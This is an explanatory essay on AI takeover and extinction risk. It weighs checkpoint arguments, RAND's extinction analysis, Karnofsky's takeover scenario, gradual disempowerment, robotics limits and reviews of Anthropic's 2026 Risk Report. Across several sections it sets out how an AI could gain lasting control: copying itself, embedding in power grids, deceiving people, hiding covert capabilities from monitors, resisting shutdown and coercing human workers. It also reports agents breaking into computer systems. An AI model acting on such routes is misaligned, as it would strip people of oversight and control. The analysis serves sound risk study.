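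### Checkpoints

Richards and colleagues also argue that a fully automated economy would take a long time to build, and that each major step towards it is a "checkpoint" at which people can intervene. They point out that people have to build the data centres, for example. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

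Swoboda and colleagues tested this reasoning by writing it out as premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity: people would have to build it, give up control over the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. The second is that people could intervene at each checkpoint. The conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster.

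This argument shows that people could stop a takeover, but not that they would. Boeing and its regulators could have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash, but they were still letting it fly when the second happened more than four months later.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless. It could earn money by trading, sway people with convincing fakes, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. The only checkpoint they find promising is the decision whether to build it, but that requires people to recognise that the next model is dangerous and to cooperate. They may miss the danger because new abilities often surprise developers and the tools for looking inside a model can mislead. Cooperation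 failed when an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause and no leading laboratory joined.

Swoboda and colleagues assume too much in part of this reply. They define a superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything and then infer that it would find a way to get resources without them. But trading profits can only buy things from people who are willing to sell, and brilliant planning alone doesn't provide a chip factory. Their point about power grids is stronger because it doesn't depend on superhuman ability. An electricity company that ran its network through an AI would need a working alternative before it could turn the AI off, and companies tend to cut spending on spare systems that nobody uses.

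The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence for the checkpoints view. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, note that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. The public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for their view that AI's dangers will grow continuously, with warnings along the way, and they want companies to invest in methods of controlling agents whose goals may be wrong. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The warning came while the harm was still limited, as Richards and colleagues would expect, but it came because a company had neglected an earlier checkpoint.

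### Intelligence and power

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, makes a more general objection in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026). He ranks five extinction scenarios by probability and places Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment near the bottom. In it, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Walsh says this "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that covering the planet with paperclip factories would require planning permission, and that the public would object, interest groups would go to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers.

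Walsh is right that intelligence and power are different. The cleverest people in a country seldom run it, and a good plan is no use to someone nobody obeys. His example of the paperclip factories is less convincing, because public resistance works best against a project that everyone can see and hardly anyone wants. He compares the factories to data centres, which people are increasingly resisting, but companies keep building data centres because many people gain from them. An AI acting through an ordinary company would apply for planning permission like any other developer, and a committee concerned with traffic and noise would have no reason to ask whose idea the project was.

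He scorns the scenario at the bottom of his list, that a superintelligence would kill us in some way we aren't clever enough to imagine. His scorn is fair, because nobody can test such a claim and it could justify fear of anything.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes how he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined three dangers often called existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

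According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand might be enough to revive the species, and reducing eight billion people to 4,000 would require killing 99.99995% of them.

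| Danger | What the RAND team concluded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Very probably not extinction, even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so warheads | People are too dispersed, and there are too few warheads to ruin all the farmland |
| Disease | A plausible extinction threat | Near-total lethality seems possible in principle, though remote groups might survive |
| Climate manipulation | Possible in principle | It would take industrial production on a vast scale, which would be hard to hide |

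So the hypothesis didn't fully hold. Vermeer concludes that human extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility".

The RAND team identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction, and thought an attempt would fail if any one were missing. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, and to control the physical systems that create the threat. It would also have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep running without people, because it would still need to kill the last survivors after society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the danger as an AI that someone has programmed to do harm, with access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. People would have to grant all of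 those, or fail to notice an AI taking them.

AI has made some progress towards three of the four conditions. A malicious person could supply the objective, agents have broken into real computer systems, and models have deceived people in tests. But none of the incidents of 2026 brought an AI noticeably closer to maintaining itself without people, the condition that Richards and colleagues also rely on. The study is therefore the best support for the demand for physical competence, if the outcome in question is extinction.

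RAND's analysis is limited because it considers three known dangers, and the strongest AI might find a fourth. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* raises a better objection, about the order of events. Vermeer's team imagined an AI attacking a world that people still ran. An AI that had already taken control would have no need to hide or hurry, and nobody would be organising a defence. The reply points out that past genocides needed only simple technology once the killers controlled the state.

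This weakens the condition about secrecy. The AI would still need machines that can keep working without people, but if it were securely in charge, it could have human workers build them, however long that took. How hard it would be for an AI to cause human extinction therefore depends a good deal on how hard it would be to gain lasting control.

### Control with people still at work

Lasting control doesn't require anyone to die. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat humanity, and he defined defeat as people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". People who were enslaved or contained would still be alive, and could still do work such as repairing power lines.

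His argument doesn't require superintelligence either. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, which examines the essay's reasoning, puts the figure at up to hundreds of millions of copies running for a year. Karnofsky concludes that if AIs with human-like skills were trying to disempower humanity, and there were roughly as many of them as there are people, "we've got a civilization-level problem". This partly answers Walsh, because even a hundred million competent workers who coordinate well have far more power than one clever adviser.

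In the scenario, the AIs then gather in physical sites that people can't get into. The 2036 analysis calls this "somewhat dramatic". It is also the weakest part of the scenario, because a fortified data centre still needs fuel, cooling and new chips from outside, and people could cut off those supplies.

The AIs would do better to leave the supply chain alone and keep paying for it. Millions of warehouse workers and drivers already follow instructions from software about where to go next, and they do it for the wages. Engineers at a power station don't ask who benefits from the electricity. If most of these workers never learned that anything had changed, the AIs wouldn't need to persuade them to keep working. If they did learn, threats might keep them at work, as in *Colossus*.

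Dictators rely on other people to run power stations and do the rest of a country's work. They keep those people obedient through pay, fear, and each person's belief that everyone else will obey, and the Kim family has held North Korea this way since the 1940s. But dictatorships also fall when soldiers and workers stop cooperating, and an AI that relied on human workers would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage too. Relying on people would therefore make an AI's control less secure, though not impossible, and would give the AI a reason to automate as quickly as it could.

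### Losing control without an attack

In the most important reply to the checkpoints argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through the ordinary use of AI, without an attack, a hostile system or a single breakthrough.

One argument is that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a practical interest in keeping the population healthy, educated and not too angry. When AI can do the work more cheaply, that interest fades. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do now. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need people will lobby governments that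 no longer need people either.

Each step in a gradual loss of control looks reasonable to whoever takes it. Suppose one bank lets an AI decide on loans and its rival keeps a committee. If the AI is faster and makes fewer bad loans, the rival has to copy it or lose business. After enough decisions like this, people may be unable to change direction even though nobody decided to hand over control. That would be a lasting loss of control, and arguably an AI takeover if AI systems end up with the decisive power. But people would never see the sort of red flag that Richards and colleagues expect.

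*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents. In the pathway it maps, AI displaces people from jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. Because no single system causes the harm, making each model safer wouldn't be enough. Much of the remedy would have to be social, such as making sure people's needs are met.

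*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of AI takeover scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. This assumption is doubtful because people who lose their livelihoods can still vote and strike, and they stop buying the products whose sales pay for the data centres. A serious backlash or an economic slump could halt the process. It is hard to say whether that would happen in time, because protest works best while institutions still need the protesters.

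People who fit boilers or nurse patients will keep some bargaining power as long as machines can't do such physical work. But they could lose their say over strategy, law and investment long before then, because those are office jobs. In a survey response published in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one contributor to the paper on gradual disempowerment thinks that either this route or a sudden one could end in extinction, and that extinction could be more likely than not. The disempowerment paper's argument for a loss of influence is much stronger than its support for extinction.

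### How good are the robots?

In 2023, Richards and colleagues wrote that robotics was developing far more slowly than AI and probably always would be, because software improves in a digital world where copying is almost instant. Their claim has held up better for some kinds of robot than for others.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and some 4.7 million in use. Most are arms that repeat a fixed movement in a space that engineers have arranged around them. Under such conditions, robots at the Japanese company Fanuc have for years built other robots, running for up to a month at a time with no one present. People still deliver the parts and fix whatever breaks.

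Replacing those people requires machines that can work in unfamiliar places and handle awkward objects. Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025, compared with more than three billion human workers worldwide. Many of the robots went to laboratories and showrooms, so even fewer were doing useful work.

One of the better-documented trials was at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where robots from the American company Figure loaded metal parts for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, with a target of placing over 99% correctly. At that rate, a robot that only just met the target would misplace a part about every 80 minutes. A person can fix that in seconds. With nobody there to correct them, small errors add up. A repair with 100 steps,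 each with a 99% chance of success, would go entirely right only 37% of the time. Figure also said that the forearm, which fits many motors and wires into a small space, was the part that failed most often.

These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and Figure, which supplied some of them, has robots to sell. They are a baseline for late 2026 but don't show how fast the field has moved since. Richards and colleagues' reason for expecting robots to lag is also only partly right. A robot's skills are software, so once one robot has learned to change a filter, its maker can copy the skill to every other robot of that model. AI could speed up the design of motors, batteries and hands, but factories still have to build them for each robot.

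On this evidence, the robots of 2025 were very far from being able to maintain an industry without human help. But this reduces the risk of an AI taking control less than it seems to, because an AI with willing human workers could wait for the robots to improve.

### Low risk because of limited ability

The risk of a takeover is low at present for reasons besides physical dependence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company would probably limit the damage if it appeared. The report acknowledges that it may have underestimated the models' covert capabilities.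 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security blog, points out that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument on behalf of the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

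The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put both halves of the finding in his heading, that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low. Quoting only the second half leaves out why the risk is low, which determines how long it will stay low.

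AI companies are working hard to remove the protection that limited capabilities provide. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much better access to Anthropic's data, examined the danger that AI will speed up its own development. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

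A dismissal based on what AI can't do is therefore true only as of a certain date and needs regular rechecking. In 2025, Brookings argued for calm partly because language models showed no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023. It said OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only a modest advance and made up answers about 37% of the time. By September 2026, even Walsh, who still thought superintelligence might be some distance away, noted that AI had solved one of the seven most famous open problems in mathematics.

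AI should lack the necessary physical capabilities for longer than the mental ones. A large chip factory takes years to build and is easy to see, so people would have plenty of notice before AI could do without them. The next model could gain the missing mental capabilities, and if it had become good at acting covertly, a test might not reveal it. But lasting control depends more on persuading, deceiving and managing people than on owning factories, so the physical barrier, though more reliable, protects mainly against extinction.

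### Which outcome needs what

The table sets the five conditions against the four outcomes. "Agency" includes pursuing a goal that someone else set, and a "survival drive" is any tendency to resist being switched off, whether or not the machine feels anything. "Robots" includes any machinery an AI can operate without human hands.

Whether the two worst outcomes require sentience is disputed only because some people, such as Shannon Vallor, hold that general intelligence requires it. Whether lasting loss of control requires agency is disputed because a sudden takeover would need it, but the gradual one described by Kulveit and colleagues might not. The three entries marked "needed" follow Vermeer's judgement that an AI would have to keep operating on its own after society had collapsed. None of the three would be needed if a single disaster killed everyone, but his team thought some people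 would probably survive the initial disaster.

| Outcome | Sentience | Survival drive | Agency | Robots | Independence from human industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed |
| Catastrophe | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |
| Lasting loss of control | Disputed | Helpful | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
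| Extinction | Disputed | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed |
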